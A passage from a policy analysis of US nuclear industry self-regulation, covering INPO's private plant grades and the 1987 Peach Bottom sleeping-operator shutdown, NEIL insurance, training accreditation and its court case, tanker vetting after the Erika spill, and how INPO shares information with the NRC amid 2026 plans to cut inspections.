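| INPO goes to the board | INPO, in the NRC report; Wallace; Pate's letter |
| INPO presses for new leadership | Wallace; Pate's letter |
| INPO's pressure leads to a shutdown | Wallace |
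| INPO suspends a member | INPO, as a policy, in the NRC report |
| Chief executives see one another's grades | Not confirmed by any of these |

In the last step, INPO supposedly shows the grades to all the chief executives in private, so that those with bad plants have to face the others. This would matter a lot if it happens. Wallace confirms that every chief executive takes part in an annual conference, and INPO credits its evaluations with prompting "peer-to-peer accountability." But INPO treats the plant-specific details of evaluations as private, though it could still show the grades without them.

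The threat of suspension works only on companies that value their membership. Camacho reported in April 2026 that several startups developing new reactors were hesitating to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors was taking part in INPO's program for reactor suppliers.

### Two years of warnings at Peach Bottom

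INPO gave Peach Bottom a 5 after its December 1985 evaluation. According to Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group, the evaluators listed 431 shortcomings, 141 of them about how staff did their jobs. Some workers had been reading unauthorized material. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low." Everett and his colleagues were so defensive at the closing meeting that INPO sent him another letter about it.

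A small INPO team went back in April 1986. That month Pate also met privately with Everett and Austin about an error in which operators had mishandled the control rods. Similar errors had already happened at other plants, but Philadelphia Electric hadn't trained its operators on them.

The NRC was worried too. In June 1986 it issued a $200,000 penalty for violations caused by operators' mistakes and criticized their complacency, according to an NRC document. Its chairman met privately with Everett in early November. INPO evaluated the plant again that autumn, found some improvement and raised its grade to 4.

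Late in 1986 Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric and assigned them to the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told the company's managers what they were seeing, and when that didn't work they told the NRC.

The NRC received the information on March 24, 1987, and ordered the plant to shut down a week later. One reactor was already down for refueling, and the other had to stop within 36 hours. The NRC described its findings so far to other plants in *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). For at least five months, particularly on the night shift, one or more of the control room staff had at times slept or otherwise neglected their duties. Shift supervisors had either known and condoned it or should have known.

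Philadelphia Electric's own investigators interviewed people who described worse behavior. At least one recalled an occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep. Others described video games and rubber band fights, and said the crew had thrown a quality inspector out of the control room and then laughed at the inspector. These were allegations, and the company had written no analysis of them when INPO saw the interviews in December.

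### From the control room to the boardroom

In April 1987, at Everett's request, INPO formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the plant's recovery. The panel soon disagreed with him about the cause of the plant's problems. Philadelphia Electric blamed the plant and pointed out that its other nuclear station, Limerick, was doing well. Pate thought that head office was at fault and that Limerick was the exception because its managers had built a good team. The panel also told Everett and Austin that they were failing to accept responsibility.

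Pate briefed a committee of the board on August 28. He said the company's recovery plan might persuade the NRC to let the plant restart, but that improvements wouldn't last without fundamental changes at head office. INPO evaluated the plant again in September and put it back in category 5. When an INPO team presented further problems in October, Everett asked, in effect, why they were telling him all this when the company had just reorganized.

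In December the company refused to let INPO see the interviews with staff. Pate telephoned Austin and insisted that a safety organization had a right to the facts, and Austin gave way after a long argument. An INPO manager then went to Philadelphia and read through a stack of paper about seven inches thick.

Pate's letter to the board followed on January 11, 1988. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation." He noted that the company had removed operators, supervisors and the plant manager from their jobs, but that apparently nobody at head office had faced any consequences. He thought neither moving the same managers into new positions nor hiring one outsider to run the nuclear side would change much. He asked the board to bring in enough outside talent and hold people accountable. He also asked for copies to go to every director, the plant's co-owners,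 its insurer and the NRC.

In his covering letter to the NRC on January 29, Austin wrote that Pate had raised "no new substantive issues." He also accepted that senior managers, himself included, were fully responsible for the company's inadequate response.

Within six weeks, both men were leaving. On March 7 the company announced a new president to replace Austin and said that Everett would retire after the annual meeting in April, according to the NRC's *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence* (1988). It also hired Corbin McNeill, who had been on loan from a New Jersey utility, to run its nuclear operations.

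The plant stayed shut until the NRC voted in 1989 to let it restart. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

### How much INPO had to do with it

The information that led to the plant's shutdown came from the General Electric engineers, as Pate himself wrote. *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*, a Los Angeles Times report from the day of the order, mentions only a tip. Some accounts credit INPO with the executives' downfall, saying it passed information to the NRC. INPO made sure that the NRC saw Pate's letter, but the plant had already been shut for nine months.

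The NRC had also concluded, independently of INPO, that head office was part of the problem. In September 1987 a senior NRC official telephoned a member of the industry panel to complain that the recovery plan blamed only the operators. A few days later NRC chairman Lando Zech rebuked the company's executives in a public meeting. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that his spokesman called it the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard Zech give.

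INPO probably had more influence on the board. In his letter, Pate had asked the directors to hold senior managers accountable, and less than two months later the company announced that it was replacing its top two executives. Before the letter, it had planned to bring in one senior outsider beneath them. But the directors also knew that they needed the NRC's permission to restart the plant, which was costing the company a lot of money while it sat idle. The NRC had a copy of Pate's letter, which would have made it hard for the directors to keep the same leaders.

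Private pressure was not enough by itself. INPO told Everett in January 1986 that his plant was in the lowest category, but he was still in charge two years later. The board replaced him only after the government shut the plant.

### Whether the grades drift upward

INPO reports that far fewer plants now receive low grades and attributes this to improvements at the plants. Grades would also rise if inspectors became a little more generous each year. To support its explanation, INPO points to fewer unplanned and extended shutdowns and more reliable safety systems, which are better evidence than the grades because an inspector's generosity can't change how often a reactor shuts down.

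It is still unclear whether a good grade is as hard to earn as it used to be. INPO has revised its standards, which could have made them tougher, but since 2021 it has also scaled its visits more closely to each plant's performance. A team of four is less likely than a larger one to find a fault that would lower a strong plant's grade, although INPO's continuous monitoring may make up for some of that.

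A grade can also be wrong without any drift. INPO announced Peach Bottom's improvement from 5 to 4 on November 12, 1986. The NRC's findings the following March suggest that operators had been sleeping on duty since about the end of October or earlier. INPO's evaluators had correctly traced many incidents at the plant to poor supervision of operators, but they missed its most alarming symptom, perhaps because operators were unlikely to sleep while an inspector was present.

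### Whether colleagues go easy on each other

Reviewers borrowed from other plants have a reason to be lenient, because they know their own plants will be reviewed in turn. INPO has reasons too, since most of its board members are chief executives of companies it grades, and members' dues provide most of its budget of about $110 million a year.

INPO replies that it stays independent of its members when it evaluates them, and that they keep supporting it because any one company's actions affect them all. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does." Nieh had a reason to praise it, since he was citing the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer NRC inspections.

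Peach Bottom is better evidence, because INPO gave the plant its lowest grade more than a year before the NRC shut it down, and Pate was blunter than most regulators. The case shows that the industry can criticize its own members. But a single case can't show that INPO is equally hard on plants with better reputations, and cases like this one are the most likely to become public.

A bigger weakness was that inspectors visited only from time to time. The General Electric engineers caught the operators because they worked beside them every night. Yet Pate was wary of having outsiders watch the crews. He thought the engineers' presence had probably made the operators behave worse. He also warned the board that too many independent checks, such as quality inspectors on every shift, would weaken the authority of the managers who ought to be supervising. His concern was reasonable, but at Peach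 Bottom those managers knew or should have known about the sleeping.

### What secrecy protects

INPO's grades were not public, so people who lived near Peach Bottom in 1986 could not find out that the plant was in the lowest category. If they had known, they might have pressed the company to act before its operators were caught asleep. INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly to its teams only because they trust the teams to use the information privately and constructively. Publishing the grades would also give companies a stronger reason to dispute them.

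Some outsiders can check part of INPO's work. NRC staff may watch some evaluations if the company agrees. If INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO promises to make sure the NRC finds out. The industry's insurer sees the evaluation reports. None of these arrangements lets an independent researcher compare the grades with what happened at the plants afterward.

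A little indirect evidence suggests that INPO can tell better plants from worse ones. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that a separate group of liability insurers inspects and rates nuclear sites. Its ratings correlate with NRC reports and with an INPO safety index that is normally private. The index may not be the same as INPO's grade, and the correlation can't rule out drift, because it would not change if every plant's score rose by the same amount.

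## Enforcement by insurers, accreditors and charterers

INPO can't fine a nuclear plant, but the plant's insurer can raise its premiums or suspend its cover, and the board that accredits the plant's training programs can withdraw accreditation. In shipping, an oil company that dislikes an inspector's report on a tanker can charter a different tanker.

| Who checks | What they see | What they can withhold |
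|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) | Its own inspections and INPO's evaluations | Cover for damage and lost output, or a lower premium |
| National Nuclear Accrediting Board | The plant's account of its training, a visiting team's report, managers' answers | Accreditation |
| Oil companies | Inspectors' reports on individual tankers | A contract of hire |
| Classification societies | The ship's structure and machinery | The certificate that insurers and charterers ask for |
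| Shipowners' mutual insurers | Claims records and their own surveys | Liability cover |

### What the utilities' insurer can do

NEIL is a mutual insurer, owned by the utilities it covers. It pays for damage to their plants and for some of the electricity they can't generate during repairs. The NRC requires plants to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance, according to *Review of Nuclear Property, Liability and Accidental Outage Insurance* (Blatchford, 2024), a briefing for the board of a Nebraska utility.

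NEIL's contracts are public where a plant has filed one with the NRC. *Errata- Nuclear Insurance Protection* (Clark, 2015) is a filing to the NRC that includes the policy for the South Texas Project, a plant with two reactors. For the year from April 2014, the plant paid $4.785 million for up to $1.5 billion of cover per accident, with a deductible of $2.5 million for most losses.

Trout writes in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, citing Gudgel (2023), that a utility must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy. When INPO suspends a member, the South Texas policy ends automatically only if the company fails to tell NEIL within five business days and NEIL doesn't learn of the suspension some other way. A company that reports its suspension keeps its cover for the time being, although NEIL's board can cancel any policy on 60 days' notice.

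NEIL has more practical powers over a plant that is still an INPO member. Its engineers may inspect the plant at any reasonable time and compare it with NEIL's own standards. If they find it has broken a mandatory standard, NEIL can raise the plant's premium, make it bear more of any loss, or suspend the relevant part of its cover. The higher charges normally start 31 days after NEIL's letter. The plant can ask for an exception, but if NEIL refuses, the charges apply from the original date, even if an accident has happened in the meantime.

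NEIL can act faster when an inspector finds something dangerous. It can ask the plant to fix the equipment or take it out of service. If the plant doesn't comply, NEIL can suspend cover for that equipment at once. It can also suspend cover if the NRC orders a reactor to shut down, as it did at Peach Bottom in 1987.

A plant that disagrees with NEIL can take the dispute to a panel of five employees of other member companies. The panel's opinion isn't binding, and an arbitrator decides if the two sides still disagree. But the plant may have to explain a neglected repair to people whose companies also run plants and help pay for one another's accidents.

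NEIL's members help pay for losses at each other's plants because NEIL can demand extra money from all of them after a bad year. South Texas could have owed up to ten times its premium, or $47.85 million, for losses at any plant NEIL insured. The multiple was only five in NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2001). NEIL had never made such a demand, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed*.

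### How much a bad grade costs

Wallace, the former utility executive, says that a plant's INPO rating affects its insurance premium and cover. Trout agrees that INPO's inspections affect NEIL's prices. Neither gives the amounts, which the South Texas policy leaves to separate rating schedules.

To illustrate how such a schedule might work, using invented figures, suppose the standard annual premium is $4 million, INPO's best grade earns a 10 percent discount, and its second-worst grade adds 25 percent. A plant with the best grade would pay $3.6 million a year and one with the second-worst grade would pay $5 million, a difference of $1.4 million.

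That isn't much for a nuclear plant. The Nebraska utility's policy for lost output pays $2 million for each week of a long shutdown, and the entire premium South Texas paid in 2014 was less than three weeks of those payments. Even if a bad grade doubled the premium, a manager would have a stronger financial reason to keep the reactor running than to improve the grade. Losing cover is a much more serious threat, but NEIL would probably hesitate to drop one of its owners for anything less than a flagrant failure.

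The published premiums don't show how NEIL judged South Texas either. NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2010) lists a premium of about $1.75 million for $500 million of cover. By 2014 the premium had risen to $4.785 million, but the cover had tripled to $1.5 billion, so the price per dollar of cover fell slightly.

### What the insurer has paid for

Blatchford lists NEIL's ten largest claims, which total about $2.5 billion. Half of that was for lost output. The largest claim, $835 million, followed damage to the concrete containment building at Crystal River in Florida in 2009. Five of the ten were for failed turbines or generators, and two were for hurricanes.

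Davis-Besse is not on the list, although corrosion kept it shut for two years. If NEIL paid a claim for that shutdown, it paid less than $55 million, the smallest claim listed. An insurer that set its priorities by past claims would therefore examine turbines closely and might give less attention to boric acid corrosion, which came much closer to causing a nuclear accident. NEIL employs nuclear engineers partly so that it can recognize dangers before they lead to claims.

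### When insurance makes companies safer

Insurance can also make companies careless, because somebody else will pay for the damage. Insurers limit this problem, which economists call moral hazard, by leaving some of the loss with the customer. For instance, the Nebraska utility's insurer pays nothing for the first 12 weeks of a shutdown.

Trout asks when an insurer's efforts to prevent accidents outweigh the carelessness that its cover encourages. There has to be something for the insurer to correct, such as managers who are overconfident about rare disasters or a company that couldn't pay for the worst accident it might cause. The insurer must then be able to change the company's behavior and profit from doing so. Trout finds that this is most likely under the following conditions:

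- The customers are few and large, so it is worth inspecting each of them. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.
- The possible loss is catastrophic but foreseeable. The insurer can't afford to wait for accident data, so it has to study how an accident might happen.
- The insurer is a mutual or specializes in one industry.
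- It has few competitors. Otherwise a rival can offer a lower price to a customer that the first insurer has paid to make safer.
- The law is clear about who pays for harm, preferably whether or not they were negligent. If negligence has to be proved, an insurer may find it cheaper to help a customer avoid blame than to prevent the accident.

Damage that appears decades later is especially hard to insure well. By the time workers exposed to asbestos fell ill, it was too late for insurers to influence their customers' conduct, and some of those customers no longer existed.

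The evidence from pollution insurance fits this account. Cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm, while cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes increased it. American drivers who agreed to let their car insurer monitor them became 30 percent safer, but these volunteers were already safer than average.

NEIL meets most of these conditions. It covers a small number of expensive plants, belongs to its customers and insures little else. Trout also takes Three Mile Island as a sign that mutuals do better, since the accident happened even though the investor-owned American Nuclear Insurers already covered the plants' liability to the public. This is weak evidence because NEIL and INPO both appeared after the accident, when the NRC was also changing its rules, so it is hard to tell how much NEIL contributed. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks,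 although it did not fund the research.

### How training programs get accredited

The Kemeny Commission found that operators at Three Mile Island had passed their examinations but were not ready for an accident. INPO responded in part by accrediting training programs. A plant first writes an assessment of its own program, and a team of INPO staff and people from other plants then visits to check it. The plant's managers then appear before the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, which questions them and decides whether to accredit the program. The board includes utility executives, educators from outside the industry, and people nominated by the NRC.

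If the board finds serious problems in an accredited program, it can put the program on probation. The program stays accredited while the plant fixes the problems, and its managers must then return to persuade the board that they have fixed them. If they fail, the board can withdraw accreditation.

The industry moved quickly once it had a deadline. INPO set up the National Academy for Nuclear Training to run the process by September 1985, and within five months it had accredited 131 programs at 31 sites, according to an NRC history. The NRC was impressed but worried about the programs still waiting. INPO keeps its plant grades secret, but its president, Zack Pate, promised to name the utilities that missed their deadlines and said they would "suffer considerable public embarrassment."

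Accreditation can fail much as the old examinations did. The board judges whether a plant has a sound method for deciding what its staff need to know, teaching it and testing them on it. A plant can do all this well and still have operators who ignore their training.

### The court case over voluntary training standards

In a law that took effect in January 1983, Congress told the NRC to establish "instructional requirements" for training at nuclear plants within 12 months. The NRC did not respond until March 1985, when it issued only a policy statement. The statement named five elements that every acceptable program should have and endorsed INPO's accreditation as the way to achieve them, but it did not require any plant to include the elements or seek accreditation. The NRC said it would watch the industry's progress for two years before deciding whether to make rules.

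Public Citizen, a consumer group, thought this fell short of what Congress had ordered. It asked the NRC for binding rules in 1986 and also sued. The NRC refused, and the court dismissed the case in 1988 because Public Citizen had sued too late to challenge the policy statement and too early to challenge the refusal. Later that year the NRC concluded that accreditation was working and reissued the statement with small changes. One of these ended the NRC's discretion over inspection and enforcement in the areas the statement covered. Public Citizen sued again.

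In April 1990, Wald (1990) wrote for a federal appeals court in *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the NRC had to set criteria that training programs must follow. The NRC had argued that Public Citizen was again too late, partly because the agency had left a paper about its decision in its public document room in 1987. Wald said this argument "borders on the frivolous."

The main dispute was about the word "guidance." Congress had allowed the NRC to issue either regulations or "regulatory guidance," and the NRC took this to include advice. Wald accepted that "guidance" on its own could mean advice, and that a regulator may normally rely on persuasion if it expects persuasion to work. But Congress had taken that choice away from the NRC when it asked for requirements. The case was about whether plants had to meet a standard, so the court did not need to decide whether INPO's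 accreditation was improving training.

In June, the appeals court refused to rehear the case, and an industry group asked the Supreme Court to take it, according to the Department of Justice's *Nuclear Management and Resources Council, Inc. v. Public Citizen* (1990). The Supreme Court declined. In 1993, ten years after Congress asked for it, the NRC issued a rule that requires plants to base training on a systematic analysis of each job. The rule covers nine groups of staff, from maintenance technicians to shift supervisors.

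The rule does not require accreditation, but the NRC generally accepts an accredited program as meeting it. A plant that loses accreditation can expect an NRC inspection and has to show that its training still meets the rule. So the board is still an industry body, but its decisions can now lead to government scrutiny.

### How an oil company chooses a tanker

An oil company that hires a tanker will be named in the news if the ship spills its cargo, even though the company doesn't own the ship or employ its crew. The Oil Companies International Marine Forum, an association of oil companies, has run the Ship Inspection Report Programme (SIRE) since 1993 so that its members can share inspections instead of each sending its own inspector.

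A tanker owner who wants work from several oil companies asks one of them to arrange an inspection. An accredited inspector spends several hours on board, checking the ship and its paperwork and talking to the crew. The report, which has no pass or fail grade, goes into a shared database, where the owner can add comments. Each oil company reads it, considers the ship's age, owner and accident record, and makes its own decision, so one may accept a tanker that another refuses. Even so, an owner can lose work from many customers if a report shows that a ship is badly run.

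Under the old system, which SIRE 2.0 replaced in September 2024, crews knew nearly all the questions in advance and could prepare for them. Software now selects questions for each ship from a larger library, and the inspector records the answers on a tablet during the visit. Inspectors also pay more attention to how people work. For example, they might ask an officer to demonstrate a task where they would once have accepted a written procedure. This should make it harder to pass with good paperwork and a well-kept appearance, though a crew can still work more carefully than usual on the day of the inspection.

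### Why the Erika passed

An oil company's inspector can rarely examine the steel inside a loaded tanker's tanks, so oil companies rely on classification societies, private organizations that set technical standards for ships and survey them regularly. Many governments also let these societies carry out official safety surveys for them. A ship that loses its class will struggle to get insurance or cargo. But the shipowner pays the society and can move to another, so a strict society risks losing business.

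Shipowners' liability insurers, known as P&I clubs, are mutuals like NEIL. They pay for pollution, injuries and other harm to third parties, and can survey a ship before they accept it. The main clubs cover about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage and share their largest claims, so each benefits when the others choose their members carefully. They too rely heavily on the classification societies to judge a ship's structure.

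The tanker Erika showed what can happen when everyone relies on the same check. The ship was 24 years old and its steel was badly corroded when it broke in two off Brittany in December 1999, spilling about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. It had valid certificates from RINA, an Italian classification society it had joined the year before, and the French oil company Total had accepted it through its own vetting. Few of the organizations that approved the ship had looked closely at the steel that failed.

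French courts convicted Total and RINA, along with the ship's owner and manager, over the Erika oil spill, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012. The courts found Total at fault in how it had vetted the ship. This gave companies a reason not to vet ships, because a company that checks a ship badly may be in more legal trouble than one that never promised to check. But an oil company that stopped vetting would struggle to explain the next spill to the public. In response to the Erika spill, the European Union tightened supervision of classification societies and sped up its ban on single-hull tankers.

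### Whether inspections prevent accidents

The Erika is a single failure, and most tankers that pass inspection don't sink. *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections* (Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij, 2011) used records of more than half a million ship arrivals from 2002 to 2007 to estimate how much an inspection reduced a ship's risk of total loss, and put a money value on the reduction. Port authorities in the United States and Australia and three industry vetting programs carried out the inspections.

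An inspection by a port authority saved about $70,000 to $190,000 on average. The median was only about $20,000 to $45,000, because a few ships, mainly old and large ones, accounted for much of the benefit. Industry inspections saved more, especially for tankers. An inspection costs far less than these amounts, so the results support vetting and suggest that inspectors should concentrate on the riskiest ships.

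The result for industry vetting is less certain than it looks because owners seek vetting when they want work from demanding customers, and those owners may look after their ships better anyway. Port authorities, by contrast, tend to pick out ships they suspect. A statistical model can adjust for a ship's age and size, but not fully for how much its owner cares about safety.

### Whether crews hide near misses to keep the ship in work

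A tanker's crew has good reason to keep quiet about a mistake that might put off a charterer. If an oil company rejects the ship, the owner loses money and may blame the officers. The earlier interviews about crews' fear of losing their jobs didn't separate that fear from worry about losing charters, so they don't show how much vetting adds to the pressure to keep quiet.

Charterers want to see near-miss reports. Oil companies ask tanker operators how they report and investigate incidents, and they suspect an operator of carelessness or dishonesty if its ship has no near misses on file.

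These pressures probably strengthen crews' habit of reporting faulty equipment instead of their own mistakes. An officer who misjudged a turn in a busy channel has a lot to lose by reporting it, and so does his company if a charterer reads the report.

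## How INPO and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission divide the work

The NRC licenses US nuclear plants, inspects them against binding rules, and can fine a company or close its plant. INPO has none of these powers. It judges plants against broader and more demanding standards than the NRC's, and lets each company decide how to meet them. Both organizations send people into the same control rooms, so they have had to agree on what INPO tells the NRC. INPO shares a good deal of information, on condition that the NRC keeps most of it from the public.

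### What INPO shows the NRC

INPO and the NRC have had written agreements since at least 1981, when Dircks sent the NRC's commissioners a signed agreement on sharing operating data (*Memorandum of Agreement with INPO and NSAC on a Cooperative Relationship*). The version in use in 2023 dated from December 1, 2022 (Miller, *Summary of the 2023 Annual United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission/Institute of Nuclear*).

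An earlier version, the NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007), sets out the exchange in detail. Some terms may have changed since, but INPO described the same basic arrangement in the national safety report it published with the NRC in May 2026. Neither organization could enforce the 2007 agreement against the other, and the NRC could depart from it whenever its duties required.

| Information | How the NRC sees it | Can the public see it? |
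|---|---|---|
| INPO's plant evaluations and WANO's peer reviews | Staff read them at the plant or at INPO's offices in Atlanta | No |
| INPO's documents on lessons from operating experience | INPO sends copies | No |
| Performance figures for individual plants | INPO sends them on request | No, except for radiation exposure |
| Each reactor's output and shutdowns | INPO sends them every quarter | Yes, if the NRC publishes them |
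| Plants' own reports of significant events | Companies must send them to the NRC | Yes |

The NRC stations inspectors permanently at each plant. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) describes the rules the NRC gave them in August 1990. A House subcommittee had complained that the NRC granted the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire a full-power license without reviewing some of INPO's reports on it. Under the new rules, inspectors had to read all INPO evaluations of their plant, record that they had done so, and tell their superiors if INPO's findings differed significantly from the NRC's. But they could not keep the evaluations, copy them for colleagues or use them as grounds for regulatory action.

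The ban on copies also helps keep the evaluations from being released under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records that a federal agency holds. NRC staff told GAO that they would release INPO reports in the agency's possession if the law required it, but they can't release reports that stay at the plant.

The NRC staff who observed INPO's evaluations normally went to plants outside their own region. Under the 2007 agreement they would accompany at least one accreditation visit a year. They could attend some of the accrediting board's meetings, but had to leave before it made its decisions.

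### When a hazard has to reach the regulator

Federal rules require a company to report certain events to the NRC, whether or not INPO knows about them. These events include reactor shutdowns and departures from the technical limits in the company's license.

INPO also tells the NRC directly about some dangers. Under their agreement, staff from both organizations held regular conference calls in which INPO named the recent events it considered significant and the warnings it was preparing for plants. If INPO's evaluators find a significant safety problem at a plant, they expect the company to report it. INPO has promised to tell the NRC about violations that the company doesn't report.

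The NRC agreed to leave INPO's findings to INPO unless a finding involved a significant safety problem and the NRC had no other reasonable way to do its job. It also agreed to treat violations that a company discovered through an INPO evaluation as ones the company had found itself. The NRC is generally more lenient about those, so companies have less reason to hide problems from INPO.

These arrangements work best for specific faults, such as a broken pump or a missed test. INPO's main complaint about Peach Bottom in 1986 was poor leadership, and companies don't have to report weak management. The NRC could learn about that only by reading INPO's evaluation or noticing the problem itself.

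### The lawsuit over INPO's reports

The NRC holds copies of INPO's documents on operating experience. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a public-interest group, asked for some of them under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Cowen, in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, INPO had provided them voluntarily, on condition that the NRC not release them without INPO's consent. The NRC refused, and the group sued.

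The Act exempts confidential commercial information. Under a test that courts had used since 1974, information was confidential if releasing it would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future or would seriously harm the supplier's competitive position. In March 1990 a federal district court ruled for the NRC, finding that the agency would do its work less well if it could not keep its promise to INPO. The following year the full federal appeals court in Washington agreed to hear the case (*Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, D.C. Circuit, 1991).

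In August 1992 the appeals court also sided with the NRC and adopted a simpler rule. As ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) summarizes it, the exemption covers any commercial or financial information that somebody gives the government voluntarily and would not customarily release to the public. The court's main reason was that people may stop volunteering information if the government publishes it. The court kept the older test for information that the law requires people to provide.

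This gave the NRC a reason to ask INPO for documents instead of demanding them. If the NRC had used its legal powers to get them, the public would have had a better chance of seeing them.

The Supreme Court largely removed that difference in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The government no longer has to show that releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm. INPO's reports meet both conditions, so they are at least as well protected as before. The NRC could now probably require companies to hand over their INPO evaluations and still keep the evaluations secret, if it promised to do so.

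INPO told GAO that publicity would reduce frankness and might lead companies anxious to avoid public criticism to meet the rules and stop trying to exceed them. INPO also worried that it would start to look like a second regulator. These concerns are reasonable, but INPO has used publicity when it suited its purposes. For example, it threatened to name utilities that were late with accreditation.

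### Whether the NRC relied on INPO

In May 1990 two members of the House of Representatives, Peter Kostmayer and Edward Markey, asked the General Accounting Office (GAO) whether the NRC was letting INPO do the NRC's work. GAO's investigators read files at both organizations and interviewed staff. They found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. The NRC made little use of the evaluations. Its staff could not name a case in which one had led them to act, and said their own inspectors usually knew about the problems already.

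GAO found that the NRC sometimes did not issue a safety notice because INPO had already sent a warning. The NRC was publishing about 90 information notices a year to warn plants about possible safety problems. Over two years, its staff decided against about 12 notices for this reason, or about one in 16 of those the NRC would otherwise have issued.

In June 1989, poor drainage at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina caused an electrical fault, and a maintenance crew trying to clear it connected a cable in the wrong place. Two pumps that circulate water through the reactor lost power, and the operators had to shut the reactor down. INPO warned other plants in September. The NRC's staff did not decide until December that the event deserved a notice, and they dropped the idea when they learned of INPO's warning.

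This affected the public more than other plants, which had already received INPO's warning. Anybody could read Brunswick's own report of the event, but not the conclusion that the same thing might happen elsewhere. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had covered the subject. The 2007 agreement met this recommendation only in part. The NRC could not drop a notice solely because INPO had dealt with the problem, but it could take that into account.

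The NRC had also cut some inspections because of INPO. In the early 1980s it sent special teams to examine how well companies managed their plants, in addition to its ordinary inspections. The teams made 10 inspections in 1981. The staff responsible for them thought INPO's new evaluations were similar but more comprehensive, so in 1982 the NRC reduced the number to between three and six a year. The teams had also been judging how effective INPO was, so the reduction left the NRC less able to check INPO's work.

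It is unclear whether that cut made any plant less safe, since more inspections of the same kind might not have helped. One of the remaining teams inspected Davis-Besse in the summer of 1984. Not long afterward, a series of equipment failures and operator errors disabled the system that supplies water to the plant's steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor. The NRC had identified a weakness in the system in 1979 and recommended another pump, but it gave the company time to study alternatives, and the pump had not been installed when the system failed. NRC staff concluded that inspections focused on management could miss serious equipment faults. The agency replaced those inspections with detailed reviews of individual safety systems, from the design to the installed hardware.

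Training is a clearer case of the NRC holding back. Pate, INPO's president, wrote in 1986 that the NRC had supported the industry's accreditation program by putting off its own training rules. A federal court later ordered the NRC to write those rules. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho in 2026 that the NRC had "delegated some of its regulatory authority, so to speak," to INPO over training for operators and maintenance staff. That slightly overstates the delegation, because a plant can meet the NRC's training rule without INPO's accreditation.

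GAO was therefore right that the NRC had not replaced its inspectors' judgment with INPO's. But the NRC had repeatedly done less because INPO was doing something similar. In its agreement with INPO, the NRC said it aimed to minimize inspections that duplicated INPO's evaluations, provided it could still review INPO's work effectively.

### Why INPO needs the NRC

Defenders of this division of labor argue that each organization can do things the other can't. A regulator needs a rule to enforce, and it is hard to write a rule that makes managers pay attention or a shift supervisor speak up. INPO can tell a chief executive that his managers are weak without having to prove a violation. If a company ignores INPO, the NRC can step in, and that prospect makes the company more likely to listen.

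INPO's pressure works better if companies believe that the NRC will act when INPO fails. INPO traced problems at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to the company's head office, but the company replaced its leaders only after the NRC had shut the plant.

Critics object that the public has to take much of this on trust. In a letter on file at the NRC, a citizens' group called Retire Nine Mile One complained that an industry group had become the watchdog, "eliminating the public scrutiny of nuclear plants guaranteed by law." The NRC was then deciding whether the Nine Mile One reactor in New York could restart, and the citizens' group wanted the agency to consider INPO's findings.

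The NRC's inspections and the companies' event reports were still public, so the group was wrong to suggest that public scrutiny had disappeared. Companies also have to disclose relevant information to the NRC's licensing boards, which hear objections before a plant gets a license. In principle this includes INPO findings that bear on a disputed issue. But opponents of a plant are unlikely to raise an issue they know nothing about, and NRC staff told GAO that they knew of no case of a safety issue from an INPO report coming up this way.

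The critics have a stronger case when the NRC cites INPO's work as a reason to inspect less. People outside the industry then see fewer NRC findings, and they still can't see the INPO evaluations that are supposed to make up for the lost inspections.

### The plan to cut inspections

Camacho reported in April 2026 that the NRC was planning fewer inspections at nuclear power plants. The agency was putting fewer resources into oversight and more into licensing at the direction of the White House, according to the same report. The administration wanted to quadruple US nuclear power by 2050. Nieh, the NRC's chairman, defended the plan for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's own safety culture.

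Nieh has a reasonable case for dropping inspections that repeat INPO's work, because each one takes up plant staff's time. But a strong safety culture is partly a result of outside pressure, including from the NRC. Safety culture is also hard to measure, and much of the best evidence is in INPO's evaluations, which the public can't read to check whether he is right.

The NRC also trusted Davis-Besse's owner enough to inspect the plant less, while acid was eating through the reactor head. INPO already scales its visits to each plant's performance. If the NRC does the same, both organizations will scrutinize the same plants less, and a hidden problem at a plant with a good reputation could go unnoticed for longer. Nieh's argument also barely covers new reactor companies that haven't joined INPO.

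Much depends on which inspections the NRC cuts. It would probably lose less by giving up reviews of management, which INPO also does, than by giving up detailed inspections of safety equipment. The NRC could also test Nieh's claim without publishing any INPO report. Under the 1990 rules, inspectors had to compare INPO's findings with the NRC's own and report significant differences to their superiors. If the NRC published how often the two disagreed and which was right, people could judge how far it is safe to rely on INPO.

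## Why rival operators share: one operator's accident costs them all

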